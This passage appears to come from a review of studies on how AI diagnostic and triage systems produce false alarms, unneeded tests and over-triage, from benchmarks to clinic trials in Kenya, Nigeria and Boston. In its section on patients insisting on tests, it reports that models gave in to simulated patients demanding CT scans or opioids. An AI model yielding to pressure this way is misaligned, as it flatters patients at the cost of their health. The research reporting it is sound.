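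Half of the constructed embolism patients needed admission, a much higher share than in a real emergency department. Suppose that 115 of 1,000 emergency patients needed admission, in line with the American survey for 2022, and that MIRA's 21% error rate applied to the rest. It would admit all 115 correctly and about 190 others unnecessarily. The true number of unnecessary admissions could be much lower, because a patient with a sprained ankle is easier to send home than one with a mild lung clot. All 42 of the patients who could go home had pneumonia or an embolism, so the experiment shows how MIRA judges the severity of a disease, not whether it would diagnose one in a patient who doesn't have it.

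### Common diseases beside rare ones

Direct comparisons of common and difficult cases test whether a model that can diagnose difficult cases also recognises ordinary illness. *Comparative analysis of large language models in clinical diagnosis* (Dinc, Bardak and colleagues, 2025) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 60 common cases and 104 complex ones. Two internal medicine residents wrote the common cases, choosing conditions that doctors in the Boston area and American emergency departments often see, and made each case differ slightly from the textbook description. The complex cases came from the teaching rounds of the Clinical Problem Solvers, a medical education group, and involved rare diseases or unusual presentations.

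The models received the information in stages. With only the history and examination, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, correctly diagnosed 98.3% of the common cases. Basic blood tests and imaging raised this to 100%. On the complex cases, it reached 55.9% with the same kinds of information and 83.3% once it also had specialised tests. With only the history and examination, GPT-4o correctly diagnosed about 92% of the common cases, and even small, cheap models such as GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored between 77% and 83%.

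This is good evidence that being good at hard cases does not make a model worse at easy ones. But the perfect score may overstate accuracy. A model that gets one case in 20 wrong would still have about a 5% chance of getting 60 in a row right. The language model that graded the answers also accepted related diagnoses from the same disease category. And the residents who wrote the cases made sure that the evidence supported the intended diagnosis by the final stage, but real symptoms often don't support the correct diagnosis. Dinc and colleagues compared the models only with one another, so their study doesn't show whether the models are more accurate than doctors.

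*Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (2026) also found differences between common and rare disease. It tested Doubao 1.5, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K1.5 and Leftdoctor GPT 3.5, a model built for health care, on 56 published cases. Half were chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and half were relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks cartilage. The researchers replaced much of the medical jargon with language closer to a patient's own, then gave the models the history before the test results.

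For COPD, accuracy stayed between 82% and 93% at every stage. For the rare disease, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 32% before the test results to 71% after them, and Doubao's rose from 36% to 79%. The models could apparently recognise COPD from the patient's story alone, whereas the rare disease usually needed laboratory evidence. The COPD result is encouraging for primary care, where doctors often have little information beyond the patient's story.

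But the study included only patients whose final diagnosis was one of the two diseases, and it excluded those whose other illnesses might have complicated the diagnosis. To test whether a model diagnoses COPD too readily, the researchers would have needed to include breathless people with healthy lungs, or at least smokers with a cough that later went away. Their error analysis suggests one reason to test this. In the rare-disease cases, a recurring mistake was neglecting negative evidence, such as a normal test result that should have ruled a disease out. A model that makes this mistake could also diagnose disease in healthy people.

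### The first list of possibilities

Most of these scores credit a model for eventually reaching the right answer. Rao and colleagues examined the steps before that answer in a study published in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, they gave 21 general-purpose models 29 standardised cases in sequence between January and December 2025, and medical students scored the answers at each stage against the MSD Manual, a medical reference work.

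Every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given all the relevant information. But the models did consistently badly at drawing up an early list of possible diagnoses, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study. To capture this difference, the researchers devised a score that combines five areas of clinical reasoning, including the differential diagnosis and the choice of tests (HealthDay, 2026), so a model with excellent final answers can still get a mediocre overall score.

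One possible explanation is premature narrowing, in which a model commits to a few diagnoses before the evidence justifies it. In a hard case, later test results can correct a poor early list of diagnoses. In primary care there may be no later results, because the doctor has to decide on the first visit whether to test at all. A poor early list could then do harm by leaving out the disease the patient has, or by omitting harmless explanations and making a serious one look more likely than it is.

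Early lists look much better in other studies. In Dinc and colleagues' common cases, the Claude 3.7 models included the true diagnosis in every differential, even before any tests. Brodeur and colleagues found that o1-preview's first lists on teaching cases contained a median of 92% of the diagnoses that doctors must not miss, not significantly more than doctors' or GPT-4's lists. Differences in scoring probably explain much of the disagreement, because it is easier for a list to include the right disease than to match a whole reference list. Comparing whole lists is also more relevant to false positives, provided the scoring penalizes diseases that do not belong.

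### Notes from primary care

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* assessed a model's comments on clinicians' notes in African primary care clinics. The patients included ordinary cases that puzzle collections leave out, such as a 25-year-old woman whose clinician had diagnosed only a runny nose. Of about 1,470 replies, 83% showed strong reasoning about the possible diagnoses or rightly agreed with the clinician's list. Another 15% were incomplete, and 1.6% contained major gaps or misleading information. One reply in this last group failed to suggest a pregnancy test for a young woman with pain in the lower right abdomen.

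These ratings are a good sign that a model can reason sensibly about everyday complaints. But the raters judged the quality of the reasoning, not whether the patient turned out to have the disease the model raised. The distinction matters because 94% of the replies offered a new diagnostic insight. For the woman with the runny nose, the model suggested iron deficiency based on the small red blood cells and low blood count in her results, which could well be a useful catch. But a system that adds something to nearly every note will also add to the notes of people who have nothing more to find. Without follow-up, a suggestion that causes needless worry can be rated as highly as one that catches a missed anaemia.

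### How the lead shrinks

Doctors' scores vary far more between these studies than the models' scores do. *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians* (2025) is the clearest example of doctors doing well. On emergency cases sorted and weighted by diagnostic group, expert physicians were right 92% of the time, ChatGPT-4 97% and ChatGPT-4o 99%. The researchers found no clear evidence that the models diagnose better than the physicians.

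| Cases | System | Doctors | AI | Lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published conference cases | MAI-DxO | 22% | 83% | 61 |
| Emergency records | MAI-DxO | 47% | 80% | 33 |
| Emergency patients at triage | o1 | 55.3% | 67.1% | 11.8 |
| Emergency cases by diagnostic group | ChatGPT-4o | 92% | 99% | 7 |

The rows are not directly comparable because the models, formats and grading rules all differ. For example, o1 had only a triage note, while MAI-DxO could ask questions and order tests. Even so, the AI's lead is smaller where the doctors were more accurate. MIRA's 9.6-point lead over board-certified physicians fits this pattern.

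Given enough information, good models from 2024 and 2025 correctly diagnosed common diseases in roughly nine cases out of ten or more, and the stronger models of late 2026 probably do better. But the huge lead over doctors on hard cases does not carry over to common ones, and AI might only modestly improve the chance of a correct diagnosis for a patient with appendicitis or pneumonia.

### What selection by diagnosis or admission removes

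The number of false alarms can't be worked out from any of these accuracy scores. Suppose 1,000 people come to an emergency department with chest pain or breathlessness. Fifty have a pulmonary embolism, and the hospital admits all of them. It admits another 100 with other illnesses, such as pneumonia, and sends 850 home with nothing dangerous. Two programs check all 1,000 for embolisms.

| | Program A | Program B |
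|---|---|---|
| Embolisms found among the 50 patients who have one | 48 | 48 |
| False alarms among the 100 admitted with another illness | 5 | 5 |
| False alarms among the 850 sent home | 10 | 255 |

If researchers choose cases by a final diagnosis of embolism, they see only the first row, where both programs score 96%. If they choose from all admitted patients, they see the first two rows, and both programs still have a specificity of 95% and a PPV of 91%. The programs differ only when researchers include the whole department. Program A's PPV is then 76% and Program B's is 16%, because Program B wrongly flags more than a quarter of the people who could go home.

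A program could plausibly behave like Program B. A patient with pneumonia has a fever and a shadow on the X-ray, which give the program a better explanation for the breathlessness than a clot. A healthy person with a sore chest muscle has no signs pointing to a different disease, so a program that expects to find a disease may choose the clot.

MIRA's entry rule is even stricter, because the emergency department diagnosis had to match the discharge diagnosis. A patient admitted with a suspected embolism whose scan then showed clear lungs could not enter as an embolism case, because the final diagnosis would be different. Such patients would be especially useful for measuring false positives, since their symptoms have already misled a doctor.

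Researchers could use the existing sets to count errors across diseases, for instance how often MIRA diagnosed an embolism in a patient with pneumonia. That would give a specificity for embolism among people ill enough to be hospitalized, the equivalent of the table's second row. The third row needs records of people who went home, with enough detail for a model to attempt a diagnosis and enough follow-up to show who was really well. Large samples of emergency records exist. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, evaluated several models on 39,375 patients at a university hospital in Thessaloniki, but they tested how the models judged urgency, not whether they named the right disease.

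## Unneeded tests, referrals and alarms

Few studies report how often an AI system diagnoses a disease in a healthy person. Several instead count the blood tests, referrals and advice to go to hospital that such a mistake might lead to. These counts can partly substitute for a false-positive rate. They are also closer to what patients experience, since a false alarm harms someone mainly through what happens next. But an extra test isn't necessarily an error, because a test can be sensible and still find nothing.

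### Plans that cost three times as much

The broadest comparison with doctors appeared in *NEJM AI* in October 2026. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026), the researchers gave 24 AI systems the presenting information from 200 real outpatient and emergency visits in the United States and compared each system's plan of care with the treating doctor's documented plan. The visits came from MTSamples, a public collection of clinical notes, as TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026) reports. Separate language models extracted the orders from both sets of plans, and the team priced the tests and referrals at 2026 Medicare rates.

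The doctors' plans cost an average of $97 per visit and the AI plans $314, or 3.2 times as much. Tests accounted for $71 of the doctors' total and $176 of the AI total, and extra referrals added about as much to the gap as extra tests did. The $314 is an average across 20 general-purpose models, which ranged from $209 to $599, so even the cheapest model's plans cost more than twice as much as the doctors'. Systems built specifically for medicine recommended no less care.

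Most of the extra testing came from the 133 visits (66.5% of the total) where the doctor had ordered no tests. Depending on the system, the AI added tests in 45% to 79% of these visits, or about 60 to 105. The AI commonly added a blood count, a metabolic panel, and cholesterol, thyroid and diabetes tests.

In Microsoft's simulation, investigations by MAI-DxO with a limited budget cost somewhat less than the doctors' investigations. But those patients all had a difficult disease, and the doctors tested them heavily too. A system that saves money by choosing tests well in a long investigation can still start investigations that patients don't need.

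### Cautious or wrong

If the doctors were right every time they ordered no test, the AI systems' specificity for deciding who needs one would be only 21% to 55%. But one doctor's plan is a weak reference standard. The doctor may have skipped a blood test because the patient had one last month, the examination was reassuring, or they forgot. The study compared the AI systems' plans with the doctors' plans and did not check either against what the patients turned out to have.

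Some of the extra orders were clearly useful. TechTarget reports that nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed clinical guidelines and caught something the doctor had omitted. If that share held for every system, each would have just under 40 such plans out of 200. Even if all of these came from visits where the doctor ordered no tests, a system that added tests in 105 of those visits would have done so at least 65 times without catching such an omission, and one that added tests in 60 would have done so at least 20 times.

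Some of those remaining tests were reasonable. A thyroid test is a sensible precaution for someone who has been tired for months, but not for someone with a sprained ankle. To separate reasonable tests from unneeded ones, researchers would need a testing threshold for each test, as with the MRI scan for the headache. The models also couldn't examine anyone, which justifies some extra caution. Telling them to be cost-conscious reduced the excess testing but did not eliminate it.

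Routine panels can cause false alarms even when nobody suspects a particular disease. A comprehensive metabolic panel reports 14 measurements, and laboratories usually set the normal range for each so that about 5% of healthy people fall outside it. The chance of a false alarm rises with each measurement, so as many as half of healthy people could have at least one abnormal result. Doctors ignore many slightly abnormal values, but patients who read their results at home may find that harder to do.

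### Tests that experts advise against

Another study from October 2026 seems to show the opposite. *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* (Swan, 2026) reports that researchers at Ben-Gurion University and Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health care provider, tested six leading models on hundreds of scenarios. They based the scenarios on Choosing Wisely, a campaign that lists tests and treatments with little or no benefit for certain patients. An MRI scan for ordinary back pain is a typical example.

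The models advised against the unnecessary test or treatment in 94.6% of cases and against a necessary one in only 0.6%.

Some results were much weaker than the average. The models recommended an unnecessary electrocardiogram (ECG) in 28.3% of responses about low-risk patients, and an unnecessary ultrasound in 42.8% of responses about patients with a small thyroid nodule found by chance. Dean Ariel, one of the researchers, says the models make mistakes mainly where doctors are also unsure. His colleague Guy Laban warns that different chatbots can give conflicting advice on identical cases, with rates of unnecessary testing from below 10% to 80%.

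Doctors also order many tests of this kind. In a July 2026 announcement, the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM, 2026) reported on 25 low-value services in primary care. Among patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter of a knowledge assessment, 28.6% received at least one of these services, compared with 31% for the bottom quarter. These percentages cover everything that happened to a patient, whereas the Israeli study counted responses to single scenarios, so the two can't be compared directly. But the small gap between the top and bottom quarters suggests that medical knowledge alone does little to prevent unneeded care, which is a reason not to assume that a model will recommend less of it just because it does well on exams.

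### How both results can be true

The two October studies fit together better than they first appear to, because they count different things. A Choosing Wisely scenario tests the decision about one service. A plan of care gives a system the chance to order any test it can think of. Suppose that a system wrongly orders each unneeded test only 5.4% of the time, the average error rate in the Israeli study, and that its errors are independent. The chance that a plan contains at least one unneeded test is then

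1 − 0.946ⁿ

where *n* is the number of tests it considers. For 11 tests the chance is 46%, for 20 it is 67%, and for 28 it is 79%. This is almost exactly the range in the cost study. The match is partly luck, since real errors are not independent and nobody knows how many tests a model considers. Still, it shows that a model could decline nearly every unneeded test and still add one to most visits.

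The Choosing Wisely scenarios were probably easier as well. The campaign's recommendations have been public since 2012, so the models were very likely trained on them, whereas no published list covers an individual doctor's decision to order nothing for a particular patient. The studies also used different reference standards. Experts had agreed that the tests in the Israeli scenarios were of little value, while the cost study counted every order beyond the doctor's own plan, including the useful ones.

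As far as the published accounts show, neither study included a patient who insisted on a test. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) used simulated emergency patients who pressed models for a particular treatment or scan. On average, the models gave in to 44.0% of requests for a CT scan and 27.2% of requests for opioid painkillers. The paper suggests, but did not directly test, that this is because the harms of opioids, such as addiction and overdose, are vivid and common in training text, while those of an unneeded scan are delayed and spread over many people. The result suggests that a model may show less restraint with a worried patient than in a written scenario.

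### Advice on how urgently to seek care

Studies of how AI judges urgency come closer to everyday use, because many of their cases need no doctor. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of the people who used AI for this purpose, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. In this setting, the over-triage rate measures how often AI advises an unneeded visit.

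The problem is older than language models. *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, 2015) tested 23 online symptom checkers, which mostly asked fixed questions. The checkers gave appropriate advice in 80% of emergency cases but only 33% of cases where the person could manage at home.

ChatGPT Health did about as badly on home care in a 2026 study that Hua and colleagues cite, over-triaging 64.8% of the cases suited to home care. Yamin and colleagues, in their work on thresholds, reported a false-alarm rate of only about 10% for the same product. The figures probably differ because a false alarm in their work meant sending someone to emergency care, while over-triage of a home-care case includes advice to book an ordinary appointment. If 70 of every 100 users could manage at home and the 64.8% rate held for them, about 45 would be advised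 to seek care they did not need.

These written cases were complete, but people often give a chatbot much less information. In *CARE-Bench*, Hua and colleagues therefore released each patient's story in stages and tested 11 models on 269 messages. The right response to each message was to ask for more information or to recommend self-care, a non-urgent visit or urgent care. They scored the models with macro-F1, which averages a combined measure of sensitivity and PPV over the four responses. Without instructions, the models scored between 31.2 and 50.4 out of 100. With a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented, the range rose to 46.9 to 63.4.

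The most relevant error was recommending care too early. When a model should have asked for more information, only 33.5% of replies did so, even with the instruction. A person who writes only "I feel dizzy" may have skipped lunch or may be having a stroke, and two or three questions would usually tell these apart. In one reply to that message, ChatGPT-5.5 gave self-care advice and a long list of reasons to call an ambulance before asking any questions. A reader could reasonably be alarmed, although each sentence is defensible.

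*CARE-Bench* has some weaknesses as evidence about false alarms. Its macro-F1 scores combine overstated and understated urgency, so they cannot show how often the models overstated it. GPT-5.5 helped construct the cases and also classified the models' replies. A doctoral candidate in public health and a medical trainee reviewed cases that needed human judgement. A panel of experienced doctors would have made the labels more authoritative.

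Nurses over-triage as well. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) describes an audit of 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments. Compared with what each visit ultimately required, staff had assigned too much urgency in 28.9% of cases and too little in 3.3%. If a study used the nurse's decision as the correct answer, a model that copied the nurses perfectly would appear to have no over-triage, even though it would assign too much urgency in more than a quarter of these visits.

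### Messages to an epilepsy clinic

Patients' messages to their own doctors are a rarer kind of evidence, because almost none of the senders has an urgent problem. In *Cloud vs. On-Premise Large Language Models for Urgent Patient-Portal Message Screening*, Moura Junior, Gallani and colleagues randomly sampled 503 messages that patients or their carers sent to an epilepsy clinic between 2016 and 2020. Five neurologists judged whether each message was medically urgent, and six models then did the same from the text alone.

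All five neurologists agreed on 384 of the messages. The published rates imply that 13 of these were urgent and 371 were not, which gives the following counts.

| Model | Urgent messages found (of 13) | False alarms (of 371) | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 9 | 8 | 53% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 13 | 22 | 37% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13 | 24 | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 31 | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 13 | 48 | 21% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13 | 54 | 19% |

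Five of the models found every urgent message, but most of their alarms were false, largely because only 3.4% of the messages were urgent. Even with a specificity of 85%, Gemma 3 27B raised four false alarms for each true one. The perfect sensitivity is also uncertain because it rests on just 13 urgent messages, and the true figure could plausibly be as low as 75%.

These counts leave out the 119 messages the neurologists disagreed on. When Moura Junior and colleagues included them and used the majority view, GPT-5's specificity fell from 87% to 79%. The spectrum effect predicts this drop, since disputed messages are the borderline ones. Researchers who keep only the cases experts agree on will therefore tend to underestimate false alarms.

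A false alarm does little harm here, because it only means that someone reads a message sooner. With GPT-5, staff who began with the flagged messages would read 61 of the 384 and find all 13 urgent ones. That PPV of 21% would be much harder to accept if staff had to send an ambulance for each alarm. A simpler language-processing tool at the Southern California Permanente Medical Group, which sorted messages with 81% accuracy, sped up replies by nearly 17 hours, according to TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster*.

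### Whether models adjust to how common a disease is

A good diagnostician requires stronger evidence to diagnose a rarer disease. The cost study gives some reason to doubt that models do this well, because the models added the most tests at visits where doctors saw no reason to test. The 2023 comparison of an LLM with 553 clinicians allows a closer look because it recorded estimates of the probability of pneumonia before and after a negative test result.

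If the probability of disease is *p*, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*). A test result should change these odds by a factor that depends on the test's accuracy and not on the starting estimate. Dividing the odds before the test by the odds after it gives the size of the change.

| | Before the test | After a negative result | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference range | 25–42% | 10–19% | about 3 |
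| Clinicians (median) | 80% | 50% | 4 |
| Model | 72% | 25% | about 8 |

The model's final estimate was better because two errors partly cancelled out. Its starting estimate was far too high, and it then lowered that estimate too much after the negative result. If it had started at 25–42% and adjusted in the same way, it would have ended at about 4–9%, which is too low and could lead a doctor to dismiss a real pneumonia. The clinicians adjusted by nearly the right amount, and their main error was their starting estimate.

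This result comes from only one case and an old model, though the newer o1-preview gave mostly similar estimates. The starting estimate matters most for everyday patients, because many of them never have a test that could correct it. A more useful experiment would describe a patient with the same cough to a model, first in a GP's waiting room and then in an intensive care unit, and check whether its estimate changes by the right amount.

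### From a scan to an operation

Suppose a woman with a stiff neck asks a chatbot whether she needs a scan. She has slept badly and has no warning signs, but she is worried and keeps asking until it recommends one. The CT scan shows nothing wrong with her neck, but it does show a small thyroid nodule. This is an incidental finding, an abnormality unrelated to the reason for the scan. When she asks about the nodule, the chatbot recommends an ultrasound. The ultrasound leads to a biopsy, which finds a small cancer that would never have harmed her, and a surgeon removes her thyroid.

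Studies have measured several of these steps, though in different groups of people. The first two are the models' requests for CT scans and thyroid ultrasounds, both at rates above 40%. Evidence on the operation comes from South Korea's surge in thyroid cancer diagnoses. *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* (Ahn, Kim and Welch, 2014) examined insurance claims for more than 15,000 Koreans who had thyroid surgery. About 11% developed hypoparathyroidism, a loss of the hormone that maintains calcium levels, and 2% had vocal-cord paralysis.

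Multiplying these rates would not give the woman's risk, because each comes from a different population and many chains of follow-up stop early. For example, her doctor might refuse the scan or leave the nodule alone. The process began with a false alarm about her neck, but the harm at the last step is overdiagnosis.

The National Lung Screening Trial, which published its main results in 2011, followed one group of people from screening through false alarms and follow-up tests to deaths. It offered three yearly CT scans to people aged 55 to 74 who had smoked heavily. About 24% of the scans were positive, and 96% of those were false, which is roughly 233 false alarms and nine true ones per 1,000 scans. Most of the false alarms led only to more scans, and fewer than one in 1,000 led to a major complication from an invasive procedure. The CT group also had 20% fewer deaths from lung cancer than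 the group that had chest X-rays.

A benefit that large, with such cautious follow-up, can justify even this many false alarms. The same scan would do much less good for 30-year-olds who have never smoked, because almost none of them would have cancer but they would still have harmless nodules.

Missed disease also causes harm, which a count of unneeded tests would not show. In the Kaiser Permanente audit, staff placed 3.3% of patients, or 176,131 people, too low in the queue. Basu adds that, on arrival, staff left about a third of the patients who needed a life-saving intervention out of the most urgent category. An AI system that recognised more of these patients might be worth many unneeded tests. But a system that raises many false alarms does not necessarily miss fewer emergencies. ChatGPT Health over-triaged nearly two thirds of the home-care cases and still under-triaged about half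 of the emergencies.

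## Trials in ordinary clinics

In a clinic, a health worker usually decides what to do with an AI system's suggestion, so a false alarm may lead to an unneeded test or to nothing at all. A few research teams have tested language models under these conditions, with patients who had fevers, coughs and stomach pains. In the largest of these trials, in Nairobi, clinicians wrote better notes with the AI, but their patients did not do measurably better. The trial recorded only some of the data needed to count false alarms.

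### How AI Consult checks a clinician's notes

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then intern for a year under supervision. In January 2025, Penda added a new version of AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to look for mistakes, to its electronic records. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool works.

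AI Consult runs whenever the clinical officer finishes one part of the record (the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines) and moves to the next. The model reads everything entered so far and instructions that summarise local treatment guidelines. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern. Yellow means a moderate concern and shows a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red means a possible safety problem and opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer can then change the plan or keep it.

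Penda set the thresholds between alert colours by putting worked examples in the model's instructions. For example, missing vital signs trigger a red alert. In early testing, gaps in the patient's history triggered red alerts too often. The requests for more history were reasonable, but meeting them all would have required much fuller notes than the clinics normally kept, so Penda relaxed the rule. The number of alerts therefore depends partly on how much interruption Penda thought its staff would tolerate.

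### The 2026 trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, summer 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Between April and July 2025, the officers saw 9,691 enrolled patients with an ordinary mix of cases. About 60% had a fever or an infection, and 35% had a respiratory problem. The trial excluded people who came for vaccinations or planned check-ups and those who needed immediate emergency care.

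The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Research assistants who didn't know which group each patient was in phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and family physicians judged the reported events.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The direction probably changed because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the other. In absolute terms, the best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients,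 with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

The notes improved more clearly. In the 2,000 visits the physicians reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the four cents the model cost to run.

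Reviewers attributed none of the trial's 33 serious adverse events, which included six deaths, to the tool. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says AI can fit safely into real clinical work. The paper's claim is more cautious because the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

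### How good the red alerts were

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42.

Those 42 cases are a share of red alerts, so 4.2% is not a false-positive rate, which would be a share of patients without a disease. The physicians also judged whether the advice was sensible, not whether the patient turned out to have a disease. The safety review did not cover yellow alerts, which also suggest actions.

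Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. At most 82 of those could have involved neutral or unsafe advice, so at least 634 involved advice the physicians had rated appropriate. In this sample, neglecting good advice was a much bigger problem than receiving bad advice.

Other results suggest that the tool did not cause a large increase in new diagnoses. Officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they assessed with the tool and 5.5% without it. They classified 50% as at risk of diabetes with the tool and 54% without it, and tested few of these patients in either group. Only the difference in diabetes risk was statistically significant. Agweyu and colleagues think the tool may have helped officers recognise that some of these patients already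 had the disease. However, the paper compares testing and referral for only a few conditions, so the trial could have missed an increase in other tests, such as routine blood counts.

### The earlier Penda study

Korom and colleagues tested nearly the same tool in the same network a few months before the trial, so the two studies are easy to confuse.

| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January–April 2025 | April–July 2025 |
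| Size | 39,849 visits, 15 clinics | 9,691 patients, 16 clinics |
| Main outcome | Errors that physicians found in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Main result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | No significant difference |
| Pressure on staff to act on alerts | Coaching and comparison with colleagues | No added incentives |
| Funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |

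Both studies divided clinicians at random, and neither found a significant benefit for patients. In the 2025 study, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the comparison group said they were not feeling better when called about a week later, but fewer than 40% of patients answered. The two sets of results are compatible, since the tool improves what clinicians write down but has only a small effect, if any, on patients.

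The earlier study contains more information about false alarms. In the comparison group, AI Consult ran in "shadow mode", which recorded its alerts without showing them to anyone. In 45–50% of these ordinary visits, its first response for at least one part of the record was red, which would have interrupted the clinician.

Independent physicians, who didn't know about the tool, rated a random sample of notes from both groups. The next table shows how often they found an error, by the colour of the tool's last response on that part of the record.

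| Last response | Error in diagnosis | Error in tests ordered | Error in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 29.4% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 32.5% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 30.7% | 33.6% |

The colours were informative about errors in diagnosis and treatment. When the diagnosis stayed red, though, physicians still found no diagnostic error in 53.8% of visits, which roughly estimates the share of false alarms. The colours did little to identify testing errors, which physicians found about as often under a green light as under a red one. However, the red group was small, and its true rate could be anywhere from 20% to 41%. The result for tests is discouraging because, in the cost study, AI systems' plans often included tests that the doctor had not ordered.

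The 53.8% figure is rough. The physicians read notes without seeing the patients, and pairs of them agreed only modestly on whether a diagnosis was wrong (a kappa of 0.23). When a clinician corrected a real mistake, the light usually changed to yellow or green, which removed the most helpful alerts from the red row. The remaining alerts may make the tool look worse than it is.

False alarms also take up time. In the 2025 study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, though the later trial found a median of 11 minutes in both groups. In a survey, some clinicians complained of alert fatigue, and one asked that the tool stop exaggerating conditions that need only simple management.

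### Laboratory tests in Kano

The Penda physicians had to judge most alerts from the written record. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues ran a stricter check at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, for *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026). Community health workers saw 660 patients and drafted a care plan for each. A language model commented on the draft, and the health worker could then revise it. A physician at the clinic independently examined each patient and provided the actual treatment, so the model's advice could not affect patients' treatment.

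The researchers then offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients whose symptoms, age and sex made testing plausible, whether or not anyone had ordered the tests. The tests could therefore reveal the model's wrong suggestions even when the health worker had ignored them, as well as diseases that both the worker and the model had missed.

The model's advice led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add tests for urinary infection and anaemia that came back negative. It did not significantly increase the number of urinary infections and anaemia cases detected. The designers had written the model's instructions to discourage excessive testing, so a system without such instructions might have added more tests. Counting only the total number of tests can mislead, because the total stays the same if a system removes ten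 pointless malaria tests and adds ten pointless urine tests.

After reading the advice, health workers changed the diagnosis in 41% of their notes, the tests in 33% and the prescriptions in 54%. Academic physicians who later read the notes preferred the revised versions, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The Penda results may have the same problem, because the physicians who rated diagnoses and treatment plans there also worked from notes, and a plan can become more thorough and better argued on paper without fitting the patient any better.

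These patients differed somewhat from a typical primary care population. Physicians considered a third of them seriously ill, and the health workers would have referred 77% to a physician outside the study. The false-positive results cover only three conditions, in people whose symptoms could indicate those conditions.

### AMIE before an urgent care visit

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) takes a patient's history by text chat and suggests possible diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. One hundred adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while a physician watched live and could step in. Each patient's own doctor received the transcript before the visit.

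No supervisor had to stop a chat. Eight weeks later, three internists read the records of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments and decided on a final diagnosis for each. That diagnosis was among the first seven entries on AMIE's list for 90% of patients, in the top three for 75% and first for 56%. Unlike the cases in most benchmarks, these patients entered the study because they had made an appointment, not because of their diagnosis. However, the study excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints.

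The accuracy figures still don't show how often AMIE suggested disease in someone who had none. For 52 patients, the final diagnosis was made without a diagnostic test. If a complaint cleared up by itself, the final diagnosis was the one the doctor had presumed at the visit, possibly after reading AMIE's suggestions. Among the doctors who had read them and answered a survey, 57% thought AMIE had probably or definitely changed what they did. Some of the agreement between AMIE and the final diagnoses could therefore reflect AMIE's influence on the doctors.

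AMIE usually produced longer lists of possible diagnoses than the doctors did. The researchers cut both lists to the length of the shorter one so that raters could not recognise the AI by the length of its answer. Raters found the two lists about equally good, but the cut had removed AMIE's surplus suggestions, which are the most likely to be false positives. Raters scored AMIE's plans for tests and treatment lower than the doctors' on practicality and cost-effectiveness. The doctors had the advantage of a physical examination, the patient's records and AMIE's transcript.

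Patients saw the possible diagnoses but not the full plans, and there was no comparison group, so the study can't show whether the suggestions led to more tests. Some supervisors said AMIE might reinforce health anxiety. One patient recovered before the appointment and was therefore left out of the analysis, but a test of false positives depends on including such patients.

### Faster diagnosis and earlier detection

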